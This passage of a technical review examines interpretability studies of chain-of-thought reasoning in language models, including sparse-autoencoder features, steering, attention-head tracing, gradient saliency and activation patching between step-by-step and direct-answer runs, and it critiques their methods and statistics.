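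For 248 of the remaining features, the language model Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning text until the feature barely activated. It found counterexamples for every feature, so none of the 248 met the group's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down". The test is hard to pass, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few failures. We can't tell how hard without trying it on features that everyone agrees are genuine, such as one for a particular programming language.

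Ma and colleagues also steered three of their top features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time:

| Benchmark | Without steering | Steering feature 1053 | Steering feature 0 | Steering feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features helped. The AIME percentages fit a set of 30 questions, so the first drop amounts to only two questions. Two of the GPQA scores are below chance, which suggests that steering at twice the feature's highest normal activation disrupted the output in general.

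He et al. had raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.2% to 70.9%, but the two results are compatible because the studies selected features differently. Ma et al. chose features that respond to reasoning text as the model reads it, while He et al. chose features that differ just before the model starts to write, and kept only those that improved accuracy. Triggering step-by-step answering also can't do much for a model that would write steps anyway. When He et al. added steering to the CoT prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B improved only from 96.1% to 96.5% on GSM8K.

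A feature for a word can change everything that follows by getting the model to write that word, a point from Ma and colleagues that applies directly to the steering result. Fang and colleagues used this effect by looking for features that promote words typical of a strategy such as backtracking, then steering the best ones for 512 tokens in two reasoning models. On AIME problems, a panel of language models judged that this produced the intended strategy 76% of the time, compared with 41% when the group only raised the scores of the typical words. The features therefore seem to do more than promote a short list of words, but the steering must still have worked almost entirely by changing which words the model wrote, because the SAEs were trained on the last layer, with little or no computation left before the unembedding.

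The evidence that a feature can start step-by-step answering therefore holds up against the objection about words, but the claim that the same feature carries out the reasoning does not.

### Features in models trained to reason

Thinking can often be switched off in reasoning models, which allows a similar comparison without a CoT prompt. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without thinking, the model skips its private reasoning but still writes a solution, so the output includes written steps in both modes.

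Cheng and colleagues used a separate top-K SAE for each mode and describe the thinking mode as sparse and intense and the other as diffuse. The 20 most active features had an average activation of about 9.0 with thinking and 11.7 without, and a maximum of about 75 with thinking and 60 without. However, both SAEs always keep the 20 largest activations at every token, so they can't show whether the model needs a different number of features in each mode. The differences in strength may also come from training the two SAEs on different text.

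When Cheng and colleagues suppressed each of the three most active features during thinking, the model wrote much longer (by up to 454%) and more repetitive text, and almost never gave its answer in the required box. This resembles the suppression result in Qwen3-4B and has the same weakness, because they don't report suppressing random features of similar strength. Removing the strongest components of an activation could disrupt a model's output regardless of what those components do.

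Venhoff and colleagues, who ran better controls, asked what a reasoning model has that its base model lacks, and tried to reproduce the difference by steering the base model. Their SAEs are unusually small, with 5 to 15 features in the final versions, and work on whole sentences, so each feature represents a broad type of step. For each type, they trained a steering vector in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the experimenters used the SAE to choose a type of step and added its vector to the base model's activations.

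For four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, this method closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three mathematics benchmarks, with steering at 5% to 12% of the tokens. On GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. In two of the pairs, steering with random vectors made the base model worse, and using random types of step closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. For four models trained on another model's solutions, the method closed about 11% of the gap.

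Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has. But the reasoning model contributes more than timing here. It identifies where the base model is about to write a different token than it would, and the steering vectors come from training on the reasoning model's preferred tokens. With so few vectors, the reasoning model could hardly pass on whole answers, but it could repeatedly correct the base model as it writes.

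Unlike the experiment that steered only at the first token, this one steered throughout the solution, and it improved base models that already solved many problems. A CoT prompt might likewise influence later choices, such as when to check a result, as well as the decision to start step-by-step answering. An experimenter could test this with the same method by replacing the reasoning model with a step-by-step run and comparing steering at the first token with steering throughout.

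## Tracing which attention heads carry the answer

Steering can make a model start answering step by step, but it doesn't show where the model gets each word. Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. If we know which heads supply the next word and which positions they read, we can tell whether the word comes from the exemplars, the question or the steps the model has already written.

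Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *How to think step-by-step* with Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Their puzzles are about invented creatures. For example, Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, so is Max bright? Training can't have taught the model anything about lempuses, so it has to get every fact from the prompt. The prompt starts with six solved puzzles. The statements in each puzzle are in jumbled order, and two of them are irrelevant.

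### Ten subtasks and the heads they need

The group divided each solution into ten subtasks, each of which produces one word. In the table, that word is in bold.

| Subtask | Text | Kind | Word already in the written steps? | Heads kept | Correct predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **Max** | Decide | No | 549 | 100% |
| 1 | Max is a **lempus** | Copy | No | 470 | 93% |
| 2 | **Lempuses** | Decide | No | 407 | 96% |
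| 3 | Lempuses are **tumpuses** | Copy | No | 407 | 100% |
| 4 | **Max** | Decide | Yes | 470 | 99% |
| 5 | Max is a **tumpus** | Infer | Yes | 549 | 93% |
| 6 | **Tumpuses** | Decide | No | 549 | 94% |
| 7 | Tumpuses are **bright** | Copy | No | 407 | 88% |
| 8 | **Max** | Decide | Yes | 407 | 95% |
| 9 | Max is **bright** | Infer | Yes | 361 | 91% |

"Lempuses" and "Tumpuses" count as new words because the tokenizer gives a capitalised name a different first token. The experiment covers the reasoning steps but excludes the final "True" or "False", which isn't a subtask. Llama-2 7B got every step and the final answer right in only 35.9% of these puzzles, and the results cover only its correct predictions.

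To score a head, Dutta and colleagues knocked out all the heads at one position, restored the original output of that head alone, and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved back towards normal:

$$\mu = \frac{D_{\text{all out}} - D_{\text{one restored}}}{D_{\text{all out}}}.$$

Each $D$ is a KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution is from the original one. A head would score 1 if it completely restored the original output and 0 if it made no difference. The published score for inference averages this over three positions. "Knocked out" means that outputs were replaced by an average over puzzles with false statements about real things, such as spicy carnivores, because setting them to zero had disrupted the model too much.

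They then removed heads until the model kept only about 90% of its correct predictions. Keeping around 400 heads was usually enough, though the first decision (subtask 0) and the first inference (subtask 5) needed more. Subtask 9 is also an inference but needed the fewest, probably because the question "Max is bright: true or false?" already contains the word the model has to produce. The percentages are for predicting one word at a time, with the earlier text supplied. If errors at the ten subtasks were independent, only about 59% of solutions would be correct on all ten.

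The group's choice of heads is odd. More than half of the heads scored between 0.30 and 0.32, and removing a head did more harm the further its score was from the average, in either direction. So the group removed heads with scores near the average and kept those with the highest and lowest scores. But a low score means that restoring the head did little, and it isn't clear why low-scoring heads should matter.

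Dutta and colleagues also conclude that deciding, copying and inferring share most of their heads. The heads they selected for inference could handle all ten subtasks, and keeping only the heads unique to one kind of subtask did not reveal a clear split in what the heads do. Some of this overlap comes from the method. Subtasks with the same cut-off in the table also have the same number of heads, so the researchers evidently used one set of scores throughout, and the smaller sets lie inside the larger ones. Large sets also overlap by chance, and two random sets of 500 heads out of 1,024 would share about 244 on average.

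### Following the answer backwards

To find where a word comes from, Dutta and colleagues started at the output and worked back:

1. Apply the unembedding to each head's output at the last position, as in the logit lens, and keep the heads whose top token is the correct next word. These are the answer-writing heads.
2. For each of them, find the position that receives most of its attention, and read off the top token in the residual stream there.
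3. Find the heads in earlier layers that wrote this token to that position.
4. Repeat until the trail reaches the first layer or the first token of the text.

In one puzzle, Stella is an impus and impuses are jompuses. At subtask 1, after "Stella is", seven heads wrote the beginning of "impus", and eight heads had collected it from the question. At subtask 5, where the model had to infer that Stella is a jompus, three heads wrote the beginning of "jompus". Four heads had collected it from the question, and another four from the sentence about impuses that the model had just written.

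Across the puzzles, heads read the word from the written steps at subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, the only subtasks where the steps already contained it, and from the question at the other six. We can therefore learn little from the change of source about the difference between inferring and copying. The more useful result is that when a word appeared in both places, heads read it from both.

The memory account requires this result, but the result doesn't show that the model depends on its steps. At subtask 5, the heads reading the question might have been enough on their own. Dutta and colleagues didn't test this by switching off either route during the trace. Pan and colleagues describe the result as a model solving the problem directly from the question while also following the steps. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that the next word has several sources but not that the model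 works out two complete solutions.

The trace also misses some contributions. It records only each head's top token, so it misses a head that ranks the right word second or one that lowers the score of a wrong word. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers. That works for these puzzles, where every word the model needs is in the prompt, but on the lollipop problem the trace would stop at the 8 in "20 − 12 = 8". That number isn't in the question, and the studies of arithmetic neurons suggest that feed-forward layers produce it.

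### The change halfway through the network

All the answer-writing heads were in or after the 16th of the 32 layers. Dutta and colleagues also counted how often the token each head promoted had followed the current token somewhere in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains "lempus is", a head that promotes "is" at "lempus" follows the prompt. Heads did this much more often after the 16th layer. They call this change a "functional rift" between the first half of the network, which relies on word associations from training, and the second half, which follows the prompt.

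The evidence for the first half of this claim is weak. A head that doesn't promote a word pair from the prompt isn't necessarily promoting one from training. The unembedding is also less reliable in early layers, so answer-writing heads may seem to appear later than they do.

A probe gives separate evidence about the early layers. At each layer, the group trained a classifier to predict from the residual-stream vectors of two words whether the puzzle links them positively ("A is B"), negatively or not at all. The test puzzles used names absent from training, such as "quiblitz". Accuracy rose from the first layer, peaked in layers 10 to 15 and then declined, which suggests that early heads move information between related words before later heads write the answer.

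The successful probe was a small neural network with several layers. A linear probe failed, and Dutta and colleagues take this to mean that information moves between the words in a non-linear way. But a linear probe on two joined vectors computes

$$W\,[x_A : x_B] = W_1 x_A + W_2 x_B ,$$

which is one score for A plus one for B. It can't check whether something in $x_A$ matches something in $x_B$, even if both vectors store the match very simply. A bilinear probe, which computes $x_A^{\top} M x_B$, could check this and would be the natural next test.

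Peak accuracy was about the same with four exemplars in the prompt as with none. The model therefore links related words in any text, so this linking can't explain what a CoT prompt adds. The whole division by depth may not be specific to CoT prompting either, since the group didn't run the puzzles with a direct-answer prompt.

### What the heads take from the exemplars

The attention patterns give the clearest support for the template account. At subtask 0, where the model has to begin its solution with a name, attention averaged over all heads had small peaks at the names that begin the solutions in the exemplars. Dutta and colleagues saw similar peaks for the other subtasks, each at the matching place in the exemplars. The peaks grew from the first exemplar to the sixth, perhaps just because the sixth is closest.

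So the model may use the exemplars to predict that a name comes next and the question to determine which one. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' word counts, but it is a limited version of the template account. At the inference steps, some heads read the result from text the model has just written, which the exemplars don't contain.

Reading the exemplars can also mislead the model, because the same invented names have different roles in different puzzles. Some heads, mostly in the first half of the network, picked up the right word from an exemplar where it meant something else. Fewer heads did this as the solution progressed.

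Nobody has tested whether the peaks matter. An experimenter could block attention to the matching places in the exemplars and look at the model's errors. If the exemplars supply only the form, the model should write the wrong kind of word, such as an adjective where a name belongs. If it instead wrote the wrong name, the exemplars would be supplying more than form.

### Gradients from the answer to the question

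Another way to find out which words an answer relies on is to use gradients. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) computed how much the final answer's logit $z$ would change if the embedding $x_i$ of an earlier token changed slightly:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{saliency}_i = g_i \cdot x_i \ \text{ or } \ \lVert g_i \rVert_1 .$$

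They also used versions that explain why the model chose one token over another. Their largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, marked the words that matter in each question, such as the numbers in a GSM8K problem, and compared these words' scores under the two kinds of prompt.

Wu and colleagues expected CoT prompting to make the important words in the question more salient, but it made them less salient on all four datasets. They suggest that the model has to spread its attention over a longer text. We would also expect low saliency if the answer came from the written steps, because the gradient treats those steps as fixed. In the lollipop problem, the "20" in the question affects the final answer mainly by leading the model to write "20 − 12 = 8", and the gradient doesn't count that effect.

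The scores also varied less with CoT prompting, both when the group reworded the questions and when the model wrote different solutions to the same question. But the scores were smaller with CoT prompting, and smaller numbers tend to vary less, so dividing the spread by the average score would give a fairer comparison. These models were also too small to benefit from CoT prompting on most of the tasks, so we can't use the measurements to explain why it helps when it does.

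### A circuit for one step at a time

In a 7-billion-parameter model, it is hard to isolate a complete mechanism. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found one in transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained these models on tasks that repeat a single operation, such as working out whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model reads the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and an end marker, then writes the running result after each input:

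$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running results are 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the model has written the first two results and is computing the third. The inputs occupy positions 1 to 4, the end marker is at position 5, and the latest result is at position 7.

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward layer works out which input comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
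3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and retrieves the bit there, a 1.
4. The second feed-forward layer combines this bit with the latest result, also a 1, and produces 0.

The model writes the 0, which becomes the next token it processes, and the cycle repeats. Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the attention into exactly this pattern, and fell almost to chance when they blocked either head from its target. They also trained a model to copy bits and then retrained only its second feed-forward layer on the odd-or-even task. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, so the same heads can serve different operations.

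Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's earlier output to carry results forward, but the second head in this circuit reads the input. The latest result is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream and no head has to fetch it. This is the simplest form of the computation-and-memory account.

The circuit isn't the only solution, even for these tasks. Models with smaller vectors sometimes attended only to every second input and read two bits at once. A one-layer model learned to write correct steps for the odd-or-even task. With the smallest vectors, direct answers could be more accurate than step-by-step ones on that task, because adding up 32 bits at once was easier than keeping track of positions.

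Ordinary text rarely has its inputs in neat rows, so a large language model would need a more flexible mechanism. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a related pattern in a model that learned to count with written steps. Some of its 32 heads attend to the previous separator between items, which may help the model track its position. The pattern appeared early in training, but its role is unverified.

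### Where the heads are in newer models

Studies of newer models support a division by depth but not a fixed halfway point. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave logic problems to two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and made them answer "True" or "False" immediately. Replacing activations did the most harm in early layers for the given facts, in middle layers for the logical expression, and in late layers for the query. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. These models wrote no steps, so CoT prompting can't be what creates processing in stages.

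*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for the heads that attend most to the written reasoning while the model writes its final answer. Most of these heads were in the middle layers, and their attention moved along the reasoning as the answer progressed.

One such head helped explain a mistake. A model simplifying an algebraic expression wrongly wrote that the constant term was 0. Just before that, the head had attended strongly to an earlier statement that the cubic term was 0, so the model probably confused the two terms.

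Zhang and colleagues also swapped residual-stream vectors between runs with different answers, such as the number of sides of a pentagon and of a hexagon. In early and middle layers, swapping the vector at the number in the reasoning moved the final answer up to about halfway towards the other run's answer. In later layers, only swaps at the end of the text had an effect, so the information must have moved from the reasoning to the answer in between. The reasoning already stated the number, so this experiment shows where the model copies the result but not where it works it out.

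Two other studies examine heads that read exemplars without written reasoning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses prompts with labeled exemplars. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), every sum in the exemplars is one too high, so the model has to infer a new rule. The table converts the layer numbers into approximate depths.

| Model | What the heads do | Layers | Depth | Source |
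|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Write the next word of a solution | 16 onwards, of 32 | 50–100% | Dutta and colleagues |
| R1-Llama-8B | Read the reasoning for the final answer | 8–16 of 32 | 25–50% | Zhang and colleagues |
| R1-Qwen-7B | The same | 14–22 of 28 | 50–79% | Zhang and colleagues |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | The same | 12–20 of 28 | 43–71% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Read exemplars | 14–27 of 28 | 50–96% | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* |
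| Qwen3-4B | Read exemplars | 21–29 of 36 | 58–81% | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* |
| Llama-3 8B | Apply a rule from exemplars | 21–31 of 32 | 66–97% | *Function Induction and Task Generalization* |

The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models fit a sequence in which earlier heads collect information from the text and later heads use it. But the Qwen models read the reasoning in deeper layers than R1-Llama-8B does, so the 16th layer isn't special outside Llama-2 7B. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that later layers reuse what the middle layers write in both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but that the affected region is broader in the Qwen model than in smaller models.

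### Why removing a head may change nothing

Language models often have spare heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring heads on the effect of restoring them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* points out that this method doesn't show that a head is necessary.

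*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured redundancy in the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by removing "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, usually ones that make a plan or check a result. With all 1,920 heads, the model solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems. Removing the top 128 receiver heads made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing 512 reduced it to 27.7%, while removing 512 control heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. Receiver heads matter more than others, but the difference became clear only after the researchers had removed over a quarter of the model's heads.

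That control also helps interpret the Llama-2 7B result. The Qwen model lost over 40% of its correct answers when 27% of its heads were removed more or less at random, while Llama-2 lost about 10% or less of its correct predictions when 46% to 65% of its heads were removed. This suggests that the scores probably did identify heads that the puzzles don't need. The comparison is rough, though, because Llama-2 had to predict a single word and Qwen had to write solutions of several thousand tokens.

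Larger models may have even more redundancy. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logic problems, found that more heads seem to work in parallel in Gemma-2-27B than in Gemma-2-9B. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that none of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B had much effect alone, though groups of them did.

Disabling attention heads can even improve a model's accuracy. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) disabled five to ten heads that had become active when developers trained two Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, but the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The set has 30 problems, so these changes amount to one fewer correct answer for the smaller model and four more for the larger one.

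Whether removing heads reveals anything also depends on the model. When Chen, Yan and colleagues removed 64 of the heads they had linked to logical reasoning, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 53.0%, while removing 64 unrelated heads barely lowered it. Mistral-7B did badly whichever heads they removed. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 60.2%, fell to about 55% when they removed the first eight heads, and did not change when they removed more. To test Dutta and colleagues' answer-writing heads, an experimenter should therefore choose a model that solves most of the puzzles, remove the heads in groups, and compare each group with equally active heads from the same layers.

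## Copying internal activations from a step-by-step run into a direct-answer run

Activation patching can test what information an activation carries, whereas removing a head tests whether the model's output depends on it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" in the source run and "The Colosseum is in" in the target run. If copying one activation from the source run into the target run makes "Paris" more likely, that activation helps to produce "Paris".

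Copying from a step-by-step run into a direct-answer run makes each choice harder:

| Choice | Eiffel Tower and Colosseum | Step-by-step and direct-answer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The prompts differ in one name | The exemplars or instructions differ, and only one run contains steps |
| Position | The same place in both prompts | Any written token could be the source, and none has a counterpart in the target |
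| Component | A head, a feed-forward layer or the whole residual stream | The same options |
| Metric | The score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" | Both runs have the same correct answer, so there is no obvious second answer to subtract |

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words with similar ones of the same token length, which keeps the prompts close to normal text. The common alternative, adding noise to the words' embeddings, gave peaks two to five times as high when they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, and in a smaller model it picked out different heads. For the metric they recommend the logit difference (LD), as Rai and colleagues do, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery:

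$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}}}.$$

Researchers who measure only the probability of the right answer can miss a component that reduces it. If the right answer is "Paris" and its probability is already near 0% in the target run, a patch can't visibly lower it further.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of matching token positions between runs by swapping SAE features at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Dutta and colleagues scored attention heads only within step-by-step runs. Neither study copied activations from the written steps into a direct-answer run.

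### Head outputs from every written token

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir tried every written token in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers of 14 heads, 32 problems from SVAMP. Each prompt had one exemplar with the same type of operation as the question, and both kinds of exemplar ended with "The answer is" and a number. The experiment had four stages:

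1. Take one head's output at one written token of the step-by-step run, and put it in place of the same head's output at the answer position of the direct-answer run. Repeat this for every head and every token.
2. Group the tokens by part of speech (nouns, verbs, numbers, full stops and so on) and average each head's effect within each group.
3. Keep the three heads with the largest effect in each group. If a head qualifies in several groups, use it only in the one where it did best.
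4. Copy in the outputs of all these heads at once.

A solution of 50 tokens needs 16,800 patched runs in the first stage. The last stage used about 12 heads per problem.

One of the two metrics is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If $P$ is the patched run's distribution over the next token, $C$ the step-by-step run's, and $Q = (P + C)/2$ their average, then

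$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, Q).$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The other metric, the margin recovery ratio (MRR), uses the margin $M$, which is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{CoT}} - M_{\text{direct}}}.$$

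Suppose that in the lollipop problem, 8 has a logit of 20 in the direct-answer run and the highest-scoring wrong token has 22, so the margin is −2. In the step-by-step run the margin is 5, and after patching it is −0.6. The ratio is $(-0.6 + 2)/(5 + 2) = 0.2$. The patch recovers a fifth of the difference, but the model would still give the wrong answer.

Dura and colleagues chose the JSD because it covers the whole distribution. In practice it adds little here. After "The answer is", the step-by-step run is almost certain of one token, and if the patched run gives that token a probability of $p$, the formula reduces to

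$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p \ln p - (1+p)\ln(1+p)\,\right].$$

For one problem with $p = 0.855$, this gives 0.053, and the published value is 0.0525. The divergence can therefore be converted into a rough probability, which is easier to interpret:

| Copied into the direct-answer run | Average JSD | Probability that would give this JSD | Average MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.387 | 24% | 0 |
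| Activations from the same question | 0.242 | 45% | 0.178 |
| Activations from another question | 0.259 | 42% | 0.096 |
| Random activations | 0.402 | 22% | −0.003 |

Copying activations from a single head had no meaningful effect, and copying them from the selected heads together had the largest. Activations from a different question still produced 88% of the reduction in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and about half the effect on the second metric. Most of the shift in JSD therefore doesn't depend on information about the problem. Dura and colleagues infer that the heads carry a partly reusable signal that supports reasoning.

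The way the heads were selected could also explain the result. Even when the activations came from a different question, the experimenters ranked the heads by how far each moved the target run towards its own step-by-step output. With 336 heads and several parts of speech to choose from, some will move it the right way by luck. This was less likely with the random activations, because there was only one random vector per head and there were no groups to choose between. Choosing the heads on half of the problems and testing them on the other half would remove this effect of luck. Patching also replaces the head's original output. If a head was copying the exemplar's answer, replacing its output with almost any ordinary one might help.

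Both metrics cover only the first token of the answer, which in Qwen2.5 is a single digit, so a patch can score well on a two-digit answer without producing the right number. The step-by-step run also got 11 of the 32 problems wrong, and on those a lower JSD may mean that the patch moved the direct-answer run towards a wrong answer. The study doesn't report how many direct answers became correct after patching.

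### Zeroing the selected heads

The same researchers then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and counted correct answers under three prompts. One prompt contained just an equation, such as "14 + 312 =". The results below are for heads chosen by JSD, out of 32 problems:

| Heads set to zero | Equation only | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected with the same question's activations | 3 | 4 | 0 |
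| Selected with another question's activations | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selected with random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Step-by-step accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% without the selected heads, and to 37.5% without the same number of randomly chosen heads. The difference is large even for a sample of 32 problems, and shows that the selected heads matter more than average.

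It is much less clear that these heads matter because of anything they carry from a step-by-step run. Removing heads selected by their response to random activations cut accuracy to 12.5%, or four of 32 problems. Removing the main selection left no correct answers on the same problems, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). The two sets had about 12 heads each and shared only about two on average, so removing either of two largely different sets nearly destroys the model's performance. Dura and colleagues point out that ranking heads by their response to random activations may pick out those that are sensitive to any disturbance. The same could be true of their main selection.

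The heads also do more than step-by-step reasoning. Without them, the model solved 3 equations instead of 11. It wrote "28.0 − 15.0 = 28.0", and it turned a question about planks of wood into one about dividing 24 planks among six friends, borrowed from the exemplar about cookies. In another solution it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" without reaching an answer. When the model answered directly, removing the selected heads led it to solve only one fewer problem than removing random heads.

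The two experiments also test different things. The experimenters chose the heads for their effect at the answer position but zeroed them throughout the solution, where the model may need them to process the question or stay on topic.

### Whether the patch already contains the answer

By the end of the lollipop solution, the model has written "20 − 12 = 8". An attention head's output at the full stop after the 8 may simply contain an 8. Copying it into the direct-answer run would then raise the probability of 8 without passing on any reasoning. Dura and colleagues took source activations from the whole solution, and many of those they selected came from numbers and full stops. Using only tokens before the result first appears would reduce this problem, although the model may have computed the result before writing it.

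Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, provide some evidence on this question, because they let the model write freely after each patch. Their prompts had no exemplars. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the final number without steps. They took the whole residual-stream vector at each written token, in about half of the layers, and put it into the same layer at the last token of the direct prompt. They did this for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions:

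| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row isn't an accuracy, because finding the patch that works requires knowing the answer. It also rises with the number of patches tried. The published success rates imply roughly 2,400 patches per question for LLaMA. If each patch independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99% of questions.

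What the model wrote after the patch is more informative. For LLaMA, the success rates were:

| Output after the patch | Share correct |
|---|---|
| A full written solution | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| The answer only | 10.8% |

When the patched model answered at once, it was right barely more often than without a patch (8.7%). The vectors therefore seldom supplied a finished answer. Vectors from the last quarter of the solution did so somewhat more often, with 15.3% of immediate answers correct. Most successful patches worked by making the model write steps again, despite instructions not to.

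Qwen's results by layer support the same conclusion. Its highest success rate, 35.3%, came from patching the last layer. A vector copied there goes straight to the unembedding without passing through any more attention heads, so the patch could affect the solution only through the first token, as in Wang and Zhou's decoding experiment.

Vectors from the beginning of a solution worked best. When the model had enough room to write, a single choice of position and layer in the first quarter solved up to 80% of the questions, compared with at most 24% for any choice in the later quarters. In LLaMA, 41.8% of patches from verbs succeeded, compared with 13.2% of patches from the numbers used in a calculation. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that language tokens hold richer information about how to solve the problem. A simpler explanation is that the model usually continues a sentence after a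 verb but often gives a short answer after a number. This can account for only part of the difference, because patches from numbers succeeded less often even when the model went on to write a full solution.

As a control, the group replaced the vector in each of about 65,000 successful LLaMA patches with a random one of the same length, and only 20.7% still succeeded. The vector's content clearly matters, but this control doesn't show whether it must include information about the problem, because a random vector is also unlikely to make the model begin a sensible sentence. Copying the vector from the start of another question's solution would test this.

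The paper's title refers to questions that the model got wrong with written steps. LLaMA had 211 of these, and for all but six at least one patch led to the right answer. In one question, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. The original solution multiplied 200 by 0.145 and got 29 pears. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote 0.45 × 200 = 90, then 290 pears, and correctly answered 490 fruits. Because the model redid the calculation in writing, this is only weak evidence that the vector already contained the solution. Sampling thousands of ordinary step-by-step solutions would probably also produce a right answer to most of these questions, so supporting the title's claim requires a comparison with that baseline.

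A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), extends the method to 25 tasks. For each question, it compares the vectors whose patches succeeded with those whose patches failed, and uses the difference as a direction. Rotating one vector in that direction made the model reason under the direct prompt, with far fewer tokens. Each question has its own direction, and sorting the patches requires knowing the right answer, so the method is useful for studying the model but can't yet be used to improve it.

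### Separating the set-up from the arithmetic

A patch could also transfer part of a solution, such as the decision to subtract. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, distinguish setting up a problem, which means working out the right expression, from calculating the result. They first tested the two skills separately, with and without written steps, in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters:

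| Task | Example | Average gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | $12 an hour for 50 minutes → 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculate only | 12 × (50/60) → 10 | 58.7 points |
| Set up with numbers | $12 an hour for 50 minutes → 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Set up with letters | $x an hour for y minutes → x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting mainly helps with calculation. But the comparison isn't quite even, because writing a long expression is already a kind of written working. The model can build the expression over many tokens and look back at earlier parts, which it can't do when it has to give a number at once. The gain for set-up with letters also varied, from about 1 point in the two largest models to 11 and 13 points in the two smaller ones.

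The group used short problems with one or two operations and no written steps to see how a model does both in one pass. Their pairs of prompts follow Zhang and Nanda's advice closely, since changing "buys" to "eats" turns 5 + 3 into 5 − 3 without changing anything else. In Llama-3 8B, patching at the last token suggested three stages. The operation reaches that token in layers 13 and 14, the numbers reach it in layers 15 and 16, and feed-forward layers calculate the result from about layer 18.

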